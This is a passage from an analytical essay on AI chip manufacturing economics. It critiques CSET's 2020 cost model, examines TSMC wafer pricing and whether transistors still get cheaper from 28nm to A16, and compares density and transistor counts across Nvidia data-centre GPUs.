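CSET also apparently stopped writing down 16nm equipment once it had lost 65% of its value. The equipment was four and a half years old at the start of 2020, so writing off 25.29% a year would leave 27% of its value, but the published figures imply 35%. Without that stop, a 16nm wafer would cost $3,064 and the chip $255, less than the same chip at 10nm and only 7% more than at 5nm. Most of the published saving in silicon cost between 16nm and 5nm therefore depends on where the write-down stops.

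### Where the wafer prices go wrong

Jones objects that the 25.29% rate "makes no sense". TSMC writes off equipment in equal amounts over five years and buildings over ten. A new factory therefore loses a little under 20% of its value in its first year, and a 90nm factory had nothing left to depreciate by 2020.

The bottom row of the table above shows the results of applying this rule to CSET's capital figures. The calculation assumes that equipment is four fifths of a factory's cost, a 1996 industry estimate quoted by EmbeddedRelated, which makes the yearly write-off 18%. At the start of 2020 all four nodes had been in production for less than five years, so they all lose value at this rate and their ages no longer affect the comparison. The 5nm chip is again a third cheaper than the 7nm one, and a 5nm wafer costs about $12,100 instead of $17,000.

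These figures show that the near-tie between 7nm and 5nm came from the choice of depreciation rule, not from anything in the factories. They aren't good estimates of what TSMC charged. The same calculation doubles the price of a 16nm wafer to $8,100, which is hard to believe for a process that had been on sale for years.

The fixed markup causes a different error. Jones says the cost of manufacturing a wafer falls by more than half once the equipment is fully depreciated, and that foundries keep part of the saving. Their margins are therefore low on new nodes and high on old ones. A model that applies the same markup to every node will overestimate the price of new wafers and underestimate the price of old ones. Jones finds this pattern in CSET's figures, which are too low at 90nm and too high at 5nm.

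Jones doesn't publish his own prices, but some of his public slides allow a rough check. EmbeddedRelated used them to calculate that processing a wafer, excluding design and masks, costs $1,647 at 90nm, $2,955 at 28nm and $6,047 at 7nm. CSET's prices for the same wafers are $1,650, $2,891 and $9,346. If both sets were right, TSMC's gross margin would be 35% at 7nm and roughly zero at 90nm and 28nm. TSMC's operating profit had averaged more than a third of its revenue, so it was surely not selling its older wafers at cost.

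Correcting this error would strengthen CSET's conclusion. If old wafers cost more than the model estimates and new ones cost less, then moving to a newer node saves more on silicon than the model shows. Jones's criticism therefore weakens the model's estimate of the price of a 5nm wafer much more than it weakens the claim that newer nodes are cheaper for the same number of transistors. He concedes that the figures are not off by an order of magnitude.

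### Design, packaging and electricity

In addition to the foundry cost, the full model includes a share of the design cost, the cost of assembly, testing and packaging, and the cost of the electricity the chip uses each year. The last two columns below show the production cost plus three years of electricity, and how that total compares with the 5nm chip's.

| Node | Foundry's price | Design | Packaging and testing | Production cost | Electricity per year | Three-year cost | Relative to 5nm |
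|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90nm | $2,433 | $630 | $815 | $3,877 | $9,667 | $32,878 | 32.6 |
| 40nm | $713 | $200 | $239 | $1,152 | $3,867 | $12,753 | 12.7 |
| 28nm | $453 | $135 | $152 | $740 | $2,320 | $7,700 | 7.6 |
| 16/12nm | $331 | $136 | $111 | $577 | $622 | $2,443 | 2.4 |
| 10nm | $274 | $121 | $92 | $487 | $404 | $1,699 | 1.7 |
| 7nm | $233 | $110 | $78 | $421 | $242 | $1,147 | 1.1 |
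| 5nm | $238 | $108 | $80 | $426 | $194 | $1,008 | 1.0 |

The design column shows the design cost per chip, assuming five million units. At 5nm the total design cost is $540 million, close to the half a billion dollars that EmbeddedRelated quotes from the consultancy IBS. Five million is a high number for a data-centre chip in 2020. A company that sold only 500,000 would have to recover $1,080 of design cost on each chip, more than four times what it paid the foundry.

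The model's cost for packaging and testing is about a third of the foundry's price at every node, so it follows wafer prices and adds no information about packaging. It also excludes high-bandwidth memory, which has since become a large part of the cost of an AI chip.

The electricity figures fall by 35% from 16nm to 10nm, 40% from 10nm to 7nm, and 20% from 7nm to 5nm. These round percentages look like the power savings that foundries announce when they launch a node, applied one after another. The 20% for the last step is cautious, since TSMC advertised a 30% saving at the same speed. Using 30% would make the 7nm chip 1.23 times as expensive as the 5nm chip over three years, instead of 1.14 times.

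The model's most useful feature is that it includes electricity costs. The 28nm chip costs only 1.7 times as much to produce as the 5nm chip, and a buyer without access to a leading foundry might be willing to pay the difference. But the 28nm chip's electricity costs three times as much each year as the chip cost to make. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the model's electricity costs imply an average power draw of about 2,650 watts for the 28nm chip and about 220 watts for the 5nm chip.

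The same columns show when replacing a working chip saves money. The owner has already paid for the old chip, so the comparison is between the production cost of a new one and the electricity it saves. Replacing a 28nm chip with a 5nm one pays for itself in about ten weeks, and replacing a 16nm chip takes a year. Replacing a 7nm chip takes nearly nine years, longer than most data centres keep their chips. A company buying its first chips has to pay for one or the other, so only the difference in production cost matters. The 5nm chip costs $5 more to make than the 7nm chip and saves $48 a year, so it recovers the extra cost within weeks.

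These figures use production cost, but buyers pay a price that also includes the seller's profit. That profit makes electricity a smaller share of the buyer's total cost. If the seller added $10,000 to the cost of each chip, the 28nm chip would cost 1.6 times as much as the 5nm chip over three years, instead of 7.6 times.

### The "33 times" claim

CSET concluded that leading-node AI chips are 33 times as cost-effective as trailing-node ones, counting both production and operation. This figure is the ratio of total costs over three years of continuous use, which are $32,878 at 90nm and $1,008 at 5nm (a ratio of 32.6). Electricity accounts for 88% of the 90nm total.

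The 33-fold advantage of leading chips over trailing ones is relative to TSMC's 90nm process, which dates from about 2004 and was some fifteen years old at the time of the comparison. The advantage falls to 7.6 times over 28nm, 2.4 times over 16nm and 1.14 times over 7nm. Applying the 33-fold figure to 16nm would overstate the penalty for using that node by a factor of more than thirteen.

In this model, changing the chip's lifetime or the price of electricity can't produce the larger number for these nodes. If a chip runs only briefly or electricity is nearly free, the ratio of total costs approaches the ratio of production costs. If it runs for decades or electricity is very expensive, the ratio approaches that of electricity costs. Relative to a 5nm chip, these limits are 9 and 50 for 90nm, 1.4 and 3.2 for 16nm, and 1.0 and 1.25 for 7nm.

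The 90nm figure is also the most sensitive to errors in the assumed power savings, because eight successive savings separate 90nm from 5nm and their errors multiply. If each new node used 10% more power relative to the previous node than the model assumes, the errors would compound to a factor of 2.1, and the advantage of 5nm over 90nm would drop from 33 times to 17. The same errors would lower its advantage over 16nm only from 2.4 times to 2.0, since three steps separate 16nm from 5nm.

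CSET's *Why AI Chips Matter*, the policy brief that accompanied the technical report, gives a more modest number, putting the advantage of state-of-the-art chips at "at least 10 times". The technical report's summary similarly describes the costs and slowdowns of older AI chips as "at least an order of magnitude greater". In the model, the total cost over three years is at least ten times that of 5nm for 40nm and all older nodes. A 28nm chip would have to run for more than nine years to reach that ratio. TSMC began mass production at 40nm in 2008, so over three years the tenfold claim holds only for processes at least twelve years behind the leading one. How far a country limited to older nodes falls behind depends on which nodes it still has, which a later section discusses.

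(The summary also says that using older or general-purpose chips can cost "tens to thousands of times more". The thousands can only refer to general-purpose processors, since no node in the model comes anywhere near that against 5nm.)

A 2026 paper by Wenqiang Lu, *AI Chips and the Economics of Computer*, still cites the estimate that leading-node chips can be roughly 33 times as cost-effective as trailing-node ones, according to Buteau's summary in *Compute Is Not a Commodity*. Lu divides chip cost into the same categories as CSET did: production, design, assembly and packaging, and yearly energy. By 2026, however, 5nm was no longer the leading node, and the terms "leading" and "trailing" don't identify which two processes the number compares.

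Buteau warns against treating the figure as a constant, since it depends on the reference chip, how heavily its owner uses it, the price of electricity and the overhead of the data centre. The choice of nodes should come first on that list. Replacing 90nm with 28nm, the process most often recommended in 2020 for chips that didn't need the leading edge, cuts the advantage by more than three quarters, even with the electricity price unchanged.

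## Whether each new node still makes transistors cheaper

Moore could treat the price of an area of silicon as fixed and let density do the rest. That price has since climbed. TSMC charged Apple about 7 cents per square millimetre of wafer at 28nm and 25 cents at 3nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's wafer pricing now $18,000 for a 3nm wafer*. Moving from an old node to a new one now cuts the cost of a working transistor only if

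P₂ / P₁ < (D₂ / D₁) × (Y₂ / Y₁),

where P is the price of a wafer, D is the transistor density, Y is the yield, and 1 and 2 stand for the old and new nodes. Suppose the wafer price rises by 50% and density doubles. At the same yield, each transistor costs 25% less. If the yield drops from 80% to 60%, the whole saving disappears.

### From 3nm to 2nm

TrendForce's *TSMC to Implement a Significant Price Hike* (2025) gives a price of about $20,000 for a 3nm TSMC wafer in September 2025. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* gives a rumoured price of $30,000 for 2nm, which is 1.5 times as much. 2nm raises density by only about 15% on average, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike*. At these prices, each transistor costs 1.5 / 1.15 = 1.30 times as much on 2nm as on 3nm. For the cost per transistor to stay the same,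 a 2nm wafer would have to sell for $23,000.

Better yield can't close the gap for a small chip. *Apple-TSMC* (Kundojjala, Wong and colleagues, 2026) puts the 3nm yield of a 150 mm² die above 80%, so even a perfect 2nm yield would improve on it by less than 25%. A large die can gain more, because a design with the same number of transistors is smaller at 2nm and so has fewer defects. For the 800 mm² die in the earlier example, this reduces the cost increase from 30% to about 20% if 2nm reaches the same defect density as 3nm.

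The 3nm price is the more uncertain of the two. In *TSMC's 2nm Customers Can Take A Breather*, Sohail cites a Taiwanese report that puts it at $25,000 per wafer for the N3E version and $27,000 for N3P. Epoch AI's data on chip components allows a rough check. TSMC's 3nm wafer revenue was $25.6 billion in 2025, and the research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that it shipped 1.185 million of these wafers, which implies an average price of about $21,600.

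| Source of the 3nm price | 3nm wafer | 2nm wafer | Change in cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom's Hardware | $18,500 | $30,000 | +41% |
| TrendForce | $20,000 | $30,000 | +30% |
| 2025 revenue and wafer count | $21,600 | $30,000 | +21% |
| Sohail, N3E | $25,000 | $30,000 | +4% |
| Sohail, N3P | $27,000 | $30,000 | −3% |

(The last row flatters 2nm slightly, because N3P is itself a little denser than N3E.)

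PhoneArena took the same Taiwanese report to mean that 2nm wafers would cost only $22,000–24,000, which would leave the cost per transistor about the same. But in July, TrendForce's *Japan's Rapidus Takes on TSMC With Aggressive 2nm Pricing* (2026) still gave a price of around $30,000. The gap between the nodes narrows in the table only because 3nm wafers get more expensive. A company choosing between the two might find them equally good value, but would pay more per transistor on either than it paid for 3nm in 2024.

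The next step could be worse for transistor cost. The rumoured $45,000 price is for unnamed nodes beyond 2nm, which Tom's Hardware takes to mean A16, a process that moves the power wiring to the back of the wafer. TSMC advertises a density gain of 7–10% for A16. If the price is right, the cost per transistor will rise by a further 36–40%.

### Two dates for the end of the decline

In the industry's early decades, density doubled with each node and the cost of a transistor fell by 20–30% a year, according to TechInsights' *Scaling Turns Into More-Than-Moore*. Analysts disagree about when this stopped.

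Or-Bach, who runs the 3D-chip company MonolithIC 3D, has argued since 2014 that transistors stopped getting cheaper at 28nm. The consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS) agrees. In 2023 Milind Shah, Google's head of chip packaging, showed engineers a chart of the cost of 100 million gates, the small groups of transistors that each perform one logical operation. He concluded that cost scaling had "stalled at 28 nm and remains flat gen over gen". TechSpot's *Google IT hardware manager says Moore's Law has been dead* describes the line on the chart as flat, while Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* says the cost had increased.

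Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, puts the break much later. He writes that the cost per transistor was roughly flat or falling slightly up to N3E, and then started to rise. In his consultancy's model of a large single-die AI chip, which includes yield losses, a billion transistors cost about $5.40 on TSMC's 5nm process and about $11 on A16.

Intel and TSMC have previously said that their transistors were still getting cheaper. PhoneArena similarly reports EE Times's view that a 50% price rise at 2nm would make it the first major node where transistors became more expensive.

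Apple's phone chips are good evidence that transistors did not stop getting cheaper at 28nm. In 2024, Bajarin published figures for them from a supply-chain report. The A7 of 2013, made at 28nm, had 1 billion transistors, and the A18 Pro of 2024, made at 3nm, had 20 billion. All the chips in the series have areas between 80 and 125 mm². If the A7 and A18 Pro were both 100 mm², the silicon for a billion transistors cost $7.00 in the A7 and $1.25 in the A18 Pro, a fall of 82%, or about 14% a year. Even if the A7 were 80 mm² and the A18 Pro 125 mm², the fall would be 72%. These calculations ignore yield, but no plausible difference in yield between two small chips would cancel a fall of that size.

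The savings shrank along the way. The transistor density of Apple's chips rose by 86% with the move to 10nm and by 69% with the move to 7nm. At CSET's wafer prices, the first move cut the cost of a transistor by 19% and the second by 8%. Density gains have been smaller since. So for phone chips, the decline in cost per transistor seems to have slowed after 28nm and ended around 3nm, close to where Bajarin puts the end.

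Bajarin's 5nm figure is believable. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors, so its die would cost $432 at that rate, and the earlier example gave between $387 and $540 for a die of about that size, depending on how many faults it could tolerate. His A16 figure is harder to check because he sells the full model. If a 5nm wafer costs $17,000 and an A16 wafer $45,000, then a doubling of the cost per transistor means that density and yield together improve by only 30% over three generations. The advertised gains at 2nm and A16 account for nearly all of that, leaving just 3–6% for the step from 5nm to 3nm, unless the model also assumes that large A16 dies yield worse than 5nm ones. A cheaper A16 wafer would imply even less improvement. Bajarin is more confident in the direction of the curve than in its level, and gives a range for A16 from the high single digits to the low teens.

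### Definitions behind the disagreement

New nodes affect transistor costs differently for phone chips and AI chips, partly because the two use a process's density differently. A foundry quotes density for a standard mix of small circuits, and real designs fall short of it by varying amounts. In CSET's model, nominal density rises 5.9-fold from 16nm to 5nm, and the cost of a fixed number of transistors falls by 28%. But between Nvidia's P100 and H100, made on 16nm and a version of 5nm, achieved density rose only 3.9-fold, from 25 to 98 million transistors per square millimetre. At the model's wafer prices, the H100's transistors cost 9% more than the P100's. Data from large GPUs alone could reasonably support Shah's flat line, although this comparison sets years-old 16nm equipment against new 5nm equipment.

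The difference in density also explains much of the difference in cost per transistor between the models. CSET's 5nm chip works out at $2.62 per billion transistors, less than half of Bajarin's figure for the same node, although the wafer prices are probably close. The H100 is a third less dense than CSET's hypothetical chip, which accounts for about half of the cost difference in proportional terms. The lower yield of a very large die can account for the rest.

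A node's age also matters, because a new process has more defects. If 2nm starts with 0.2 defects per square centimetre and 3nm has 0.1, an 800 mm² die yields 28% at 2nm and 49% at 3nm. If a wafer costs $30,000 at 2nm and $20,000 at 3nm, each working transistor then costs 2.3 times as much at 2nm. For a 100 mm² phone chip, the increase is only 43%. Both increases fall to 30% once the defect densities match. A comparison made in a node's first year can therefore make it look far too expensive for AI chips, even if it is only somewhat more expensive than the old node two years later.

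Foundries and their customers also mean different things by cost. Intel made most of its chips in its own factories, so it talked about what a transistor cost to manufacture. Nvidia and Apple pay TSMC's price, which includes TSMC's profit. Kundojjala and colleagues report that TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after manufacturing costs, rose from 45.5% in 2010 to more than 59% in 2025. Its prices therefore went from 1.8 times its costs to 2.4 times. If TSMC's own cost per transistor had fallen by a quarter over those years, its customers would have seen no change at all. (The margin is an average over all of TSMC's products, so the effect on any one node could be larger or smaller.)

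#### On-chip memory

A logic die also holds a lot of static random-access memory (SRAM), which is made of transistors and keeps data beside the arithmetic units. SRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking. Or-Bach says they stopped at 5nm, and the report on Apple's chips attributes the recent slowdown in density growth mainly to SRAM.

The effect grows with each generation. Suppose SRAM takes up 30% of a die and logic the other 70%, and a new node packs logic 1.6 times as densely but leaves SRAM the same size. The die shrinks to

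0.70 / 1.6 + 0.30 = 0.74

of its former area, so overall density rises by 36% instead of 60%. A wafer price increase of 40% would make the logic cheaper and the chip more expensive. SRAM now occupies 41% of the smaller die, so a second step of the same kind raises density by only 29%. However many such steps follow, the design can never shrink below the 30% of the original area that its SRAM takes up.

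For memory that doesn't shrink at all, the break-even rule depends only on the wafer price, so a megabyte of SRAM would cost 71% more on a $30,000 2nm wafer than on a $17,500 5nm one. Two analysts who agree on every wafer price can therefore still disagree about whether transistors are getting cheaper, if one counts logic gates and the other counts everything on the die.

### CSET's wafer prices six years later

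CSET's estimates of wafer prices from 2020 have held up better than the criticism of their method would suggest.

| Node | CSET (2020) | Rumoured price, Tom's Hardware | Range used by Epoch AI for 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90nm | $1,650 | $2,000 | |
| 28nm | $2,891 | $3,000 | |
| 10nm | $5,992 | $6,000 | |
| 7nm | $9,346 | $10,000 | |
| 5nm | $16,988 | $16,000 | $16,000–19,000 |
| 3nm | | $18,000–20,000 | $17,000–22,000 |

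The match with the rumoured prices is weaker support for CSET's figures than it seems, because several of the rumours are so close to CSET's rounded figures that they may be derived from them. Epoch AI's price ranges are assumptions it uses to convert TSMC's revenue into a number of wafers, although its check against SemiAnalysis shows that its 3nm price is roughly right. Epoch AI's median price for 5nm is $17,500, 3% above CSET's figure.

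Data on factory costs show that CSET's estimate came so close because two errors nearly cancelled. Bajarin puts the capital needed for 50,000 5nm wafers a month at about $16 billion, or $26,700 per wafer of yearly capacity. CSET's trend line gave 37% less, but CSET also wrote off equipment about 40% faster in its first year than it would have under TSMC's own accounting rule.

Pricing a wafer as a fixed multiple of the capital it uses up works fairly well for new nodes once both inputs are corrected. The table below keeps CSET's assumption that depreciation makes up a quarter of the price, and applies an 18% yearly write-off to more recent factory costs. Two of the rows use an IBS estimate, reported by TechSpot, that a 2nm factory costs $28 billion, about $8 billion more than a 3nm one.

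| Node | Factory for 50,000 wafers a month | Modelled wafer price | Reported wafer price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5nm | $16 billion | $19,300 | $17,500 |
| 3nm | $20 billion | $24,100 | $20,000 |
| 2nm | $28 billion | $33,700 | $30,000 |

The modelled prices are 10–20% too high, but they rise in about the right proportion. More expensive factories can therefore explain most of the increase from 5nm to 2nm, without assuming that TSMC has raised its margin. Bajarin also estimates that an A16 factory costs $28–30 billion. At $30 billion, the same calculation gives a wafer price of about $36,000, so a price of $45,000 would need another explanation, such as extra processing steps or a higher margin.

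### Why 5nm wafers did not get cheaper

The method fails when used to track one node's wafer price over time. CSET's write-down would have brought a 5nm wafer below $6,000 by 2025, a third of what Epoch AI assumes. The lowest recent estimate, about $15,000 in Tom's Hardware's report on 2nm prices, is only 12% below the 2020 figure. General US prices rose by about a quarter over those years, so a 5nm wafer did get somewhat cheaper after inflation, but by far less than the write-down implies. EmbeddedRelated's estimate of $8,300 for early 2022, which seemed to support the write-down, now looks like the result of an incorrect wafer count.

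TSMC's costs surely fell, because it had fully depreciated its first 5nm machines by 2025. Jones said foundries keep part of this saving, and here TSMC appears to have kept nearly all of it.

Equipment that has been paid for still has other uses. TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said on its January 2026 earnings call that the company was converting some 5nm capacity to 3nm, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Addresses Speculations of a 20% Wafer ASP Increase* (2026). TSMC will not use a machine to make 5nm wafers for $6,000 if it could help make a $20,000 3nm wafer, whatever the machine's book value. Depreciation could lower prices again if TSMC had idle 5nm machines with no better use.

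The rise in TSMC's average wafer price overstates the increase at any one node, because much of it comes from customers moving to newer nodes, which have higher prices from the start. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's average wafer price jumped 22% in one year* reports an average of $6,611 in late 2023. AI Gossip (2026), reposting Kundojjala, says the average stayed nearly flat from 2005 to 2018 and then almost tripled in seven years. A forecaster who applied the average increase to 5nm would overstate how much its price rose, the opposite of CSET's mistake.

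### The price rises for 2027

TSMC is now raising prices on both old and new nodes. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly raise quotes on advanced process nodes* reported increases of 5–10% for 2026. In July 2026, Kalia and Shah of Reuters relayed a Nikkei Asia report of another 5–10% increase from the start of 2027, with up to 10% on the 12nm, 16nm and 28nm processes. If both rounds apply to a $17,500 5nm wafer, it will cost $19,300–21,200 in 2027, well above its estimated launch price.

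The reported increases have grown during the year. 金融界's *再涨价！消息称台积电先进晶圆价格2027Q1拟计划再上调6%~8%* (2026), a Chinese financial site's repost of a Korean report from October, adds 6–8% on the most advanced wafers to the 10–20% already decided. Together, these increases would raise the price of a $30,000 wafer to between $35,000 and $39,000. In November, TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) said foundries were telling chip designers to expect increases of 10% to more than 20%. The timing is also unclear. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15% in second half* (2026) expected a 15% rise in the 3nm price by the end of 2026, but TrendForce's *Foundry Market Bulletin* (2026), published four days earlier, said TSMC had deferred that rise and would add it to the one in early 2027. TSMC doesn't comment on its prices, but says its pricing is "strategic,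 not opportunistic".

Higher costs explain some of the price increases. Nikkei's sources cite materials, equipment and factories abroad, and Huang said in January that price gains had mostly offset higher costs, while full factories had done more for profits. But the price of new machines can't easily explain increases on 28nm and 16nm, where TSMC finished paying for much of the equipment years ago. Culpium's *TSMC Clients Handed Price Hikes Across All Advanced Nodes* reports that managers told sales staff early in 2026 to find ways to charge more, after watching memory makers do so. If costs stayed the same, a 5% price rise on everything would raise gross margin from 60% to about 62%.

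The surcharges are even clearer evidence of pricing power. Shilov (2026) reports in *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* that customers who want more high-performance capacity than they originally ordered will pay another 10–15%. The extra wafers probably don't cost TSMC 10–15% more to make, but it can charge more for them because AI companies will pay.

TSMC could probably raise prices further than it has. TechNode reports that TSMC was making 160,000–175,000 3nm wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026 and still couldn't meet demand. TechSpot relays a report that TSMC now also considers customers' finances and the progress of their data centres when it allocates capacity, and demands cash for orders above a credit limit. If TSMC has to choose among willing buyers, it is charging less than the market would bear. Memory makers raised prices by 65–90% in the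 first quarter of 2026, according to Culpium, but TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, has said he wants to avoid abrupt increases. A forecast that ties wafer prices to costs has to allow for the chance that TSMC raises prices abruptly anyway.

Competition could lower prices. TrendForce's July figures put a 2nm wafer from Samsung at about $20,000, a third less than TSMC's, and the Japanese newcomer Rapidus is aiming for $18,460–21,540 when it begins mass production in 2027. By the same break-even rule, Samsung's wafer is the better buy at equal density if its yield is more than two thirds of TSMC's. Kundojjala and colleagues put Samsung's 3nm yields at 30–40%, against more than 80% for TSMC. At yields like those, Samsung's chips would cost more despite the cheaper wafer. Samsung is aiming for more than 70% on its second 2nm process. At 70%, against 80% for TSMC, its working dies would cost about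 24% less. A customer would still have to pay to redesign its chips for a different process, which Kundojjala and colleagues estimate would have cost Apple $2–5 billion.

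## Why real AI chips do not keep a fixed transistor count

A "fixed transistor count" can refer to either of two assumptions, and CSET's model makes both. The first is that a buyer gets the same number of transistors whichever node the chip comes from, so the model prices 90.7 billion transistors on every node. The second is that each node has a typical transistor density or count, so a chip's transistor count can be estimated from its node.

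Neither assumption describes Nvidia's data-centre chips well. Their transistor count has risen 22-fold since 2016, and it has differed by a factor of 2.6 between chips made on nearly the same process.

### Six generations of Nvidia chips

| Chip | Node | Dies | Area per die | Transistors | Transistors per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 (2016) | 16nm | 1 | 610 mm² | 15.3 billion | 25 million |
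| V100 (2017) | 12nm | 1 | 815 mm² | 21.1 billion | 26 million |
| A100 (2020) | 7nm | 1 | 826 mm² | 54.2 billion | 66 million |
| H100 (2022) | 4N (5nm family) | 1 | 814 mm² | 80 billion | 98 million |
| B200 (2024) | 4NP (5nm family) | 2 | about 800 mm² | 208 billion | about 130 million |
| Rubin (2026) | 3nm | 2 | about 800 mm² | 336 billion | about 210 million |

The figures for the four single-die chips come from Nvidia's technical posts on the P100 (*Inside Pascal*, 2016), V100 (2017), A100 (2020) and H100 (2022). The H100's 4N process belongs to the 5nm family, and TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GH100* lists it as 5nm, though many sources call it 4nm.

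The areas of the newest dies are less certain. NVIDIA describes the B200's two dies only as "reticle-sized". According to Readly (2024), any die above 800 mm² is effectively at the reticle limit. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026) puts each Rubin die at around 800 mm², and Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* says Rubin uses a 3nm process. If each die filled the full 858 mm² reticle, the densities would be 121 million transistors per mm² for the B200 and 196 million for Rubin.

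Rubin's density could be even lower. valley.town's *Vera Rubin Decoded Pt. 2*, a weaker source than the others, reports that Rubin's input and output circuits are on separate chiplets. If those chiplets add a tenth to the total silicon area, the average density is about 190 million transistors per square millimeter.

A chip's transistor count is its number of dies, times the area of each die, times the density. This table splits each generation's growth into total silicon area and density:

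| Step | Transistors | Total silicon area | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100 to V100 | × 1.38 | × 1.34 | × 1.03 |
| V100 to A100 | × 2.57 | × 1.01 | × 2.53 |
| A100 to H100 | × 1.48 | × 0.99 | × 1.50 |
| H100 to B200 | × 2.60 | × 1.97 | × 1.32 |
| B200 to Rubin | × 1.62 | × 1.00 | × 1.62 |

When a new node was available, Nvidia used the extra density to add transistors while keeping the silicon area about the same, and when there was no new node, it used more silicon.

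The V100 is the clearest case of a chip that gained transistors through a larger die. Its 12nm process was basically a refinement of 16nm, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia reveals Volta GV100 GPU and the Tesla V100*, and density hardly changed, so Nvidia made the die a third larger. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Volta Unveiled* called it "the biggest GPU they can get away with", and Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2017* (2017) noted that the die nearly filled the reticle. That left almost no room for a larger single die, so the A100 and H100 have about the same area as the V100.

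The Next Platform reports that Nvidia had been unable to use TSMC's 3nm process for the B200, and Readly explains that the refined 4nm process wouldn't fit many more transistors into a given area. Nvidia therefore added silicon by joining two dies. Nvidia's Rubin also has two dies, and its extra transistors come from the move to 3nm.

The V100 and B200 steps together multiplied the transistor count by 3.6 with little change in the manufacturing process. The three steps that moved to a new node multiplied it by 6.1. A forecaster who knew TSMC's schedule of new nodes perfectly would still have missed a large part of the growth.

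### How far the node determines density

On some nodes, density is nearly constant. Before the P100, Nvidia sold two data-centre chips made at 28nm, the K40 with 7.1 billion transistors and the M40 with 8 billion, at densities of 12.9 and 13.3 million per square millimetre. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 30-Series Ampere Architecture Deep Dive* gives figures for two graphics chips that Samsung made for Nvidia on a single process. The larger has 28.3 billion transistors and the smaller 17.4 billion, but their densities are within 2% of each other, at about 45 and 44 million. A forecaster who knew the node could have predicted the density of these chips, but not their transistor counts, which depended on how large a die Nvidia chose to make.

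Density varies much more within the 5nm family. The H100 has 98 million transistors per square millimetre. Lynskey's *NVIDIA GPU Architectures Series* gives 125.5 million for AD102, a graphics chip on the same 4N process, which is 28% more. The B200, on a slightly revised version of that process, has about 130 million. Data-centre chips need many circuits to send signals off the die, and these circuits take up a lot of area for few transistors, which may explain part of the gap between the H100 and AD102. But the B200 needs them too, so Nvidia probably also found ways to pack the rest of the die more tightly.

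The A100 reached nearly four fifths of the density that CSET's model implies for its node, the H100 two thirds, and the B200 more than four fifths. These differences are large enough to reverse the model's conclusion about cost. At CSET's wafer prices, which are the same for the H100 and B200, a transistor costs 9% more on the H100 than on the P100, as the previous section found, but 12–18% less on the B200, depending on the exact area of the dies.

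Nvidia's counts also include transistors that the buyer can't use. The A100's die has 128 processor cores, but 20 of them (16%) are switched off. On the H100, 8% are switched off. Part of the growth in usable transistors between the two chips therefore came from switching off fewer cores, and the published counts don't include that part.

Different products can also have the same transistor count. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) explains that the H100 and its successor, the H200, contain the same logic die, but the H200 has more and newer memory. Blackwell Ultra, an upgraded B200, has the same 208 billion transistors on the same process, but NVIDIA rates it at 15 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, compared with 10 quadrillion for the B200.

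### Four things to hold fixed

Comparing the cost of two nodes requires holding something constant, and the choice can matter more than the wafer prices. The table below compares 16nm with 5nm at CSET's prices, counting only the cost of the logic silicon:

| Held fixed | 16nm | 5nm | Change | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors (90.7 billion) | $331 | $238 | −28% | What would this design cost on another node? |
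| Die area (610 mm²) | $56 | $238 | 4.3 times as much | What will a die of the same size cost? |
| Performance (one P100) | $56 | $7 | −88% | What will a given amount of computing cost? |
| Budget ($1,000 of silicon) | 380 trillion operations per second | 3,150 trillion | 8.3 times as much | How much computing will a given sum buy? |

For the fixed-area row, CSET's model gives about 71 working 610 mm² dies per wafer on either node, so the price of a die rises in proportion to the price of a wafer.

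People have confused the fixed-area comparison with the fixed-transistor one. *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000* presents CSET's figures of $233 at 7nm and $238 at 5nm as prices for a die of about 600 mm². But the 7nm chip in CSET's model covers nearly 1,100 mm². A 610 mm² die at 7nm costs $131 in the model, so moving to 5nm without changing the area raises the cost by 82%, not 2%.

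The performance and budget rows use real chips, because a model that contains only transistors can't say how fast they compute. The P100's peak speed is 21.2 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and NVIDIA announced about 1,000 trillion for the H100, or 47 times as many. The H100's larger die costs $318 at the model's price per square millimetre, 5.7 times as much as the P100's. Dividing $318 by 47 gives about $7 for one P100's worth of computing. (The $318 is somewhat low, because the model's allowance for wasted silicon suits a 610 mm² die.)

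Most of the 88% saving comes from changes in chip design, which the next section covers, so it isn't a better measure of manufacturing progress than the 28% saving at a fixed transistor count. Computing can get cheaper even without a new node. IFP estimates that the H200 delivers 70% as much 8-bit computing per dollar of chip price as the B300, the top version of Blackwell Ultra. A buyer who switches to the B300 therefore pays 30% less for the same peak computing, although both chips use TSMC's 4nm process. A fixed-transistor model with one wafer price for that process would show no saving.

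Fixing performance and fixing the budget give reciprocal ratios. If a computation costs an eighth as much, the same money buys eight times as much computing. A researcher who wants to know when a training run of a given size will become affordable should fix performance, and a company deciding how much to spend on a data centre should fix the budget.

At Epoch AI's prices, $34,000 would have bought about six P100s in 2016 or one H100 in 2022. Together, the six P100s perform 127 trillion 16-bit operations per second and draw up to 1,800 watts. The H100 performs about eight times as many operations per second and draws up to 700 watts. (Epoch AI's seventeenfold gain per dollar probably counts the H100's 8-bit speed, which is twice its 16-bit speed.) A forecast would therefore overestimate the number of chips sold if it assumed that eight times as much computing required eight times as many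 chips.

### What a fixed count is good for

Holding the number of transistors fixed is a sensible way to isolate the effect of manufacturing. Consumer price indexes similarly price a fixed basket of goods, so that a change in what people buy doesn't look like a change in prices.

The P100 and V100 show why holding the transistor count fixed is useful. CSET's model gives 16nm and 12nm wafers the same price, so the V100's silicon costs 34% more than the P100's entirely because Nvidia chose to make a larger die. The increase is therefore not evidence of whether 12nm is an expensive process. With the transistor count fixed, the cost falls by 3% because 12nm is slightly denser.

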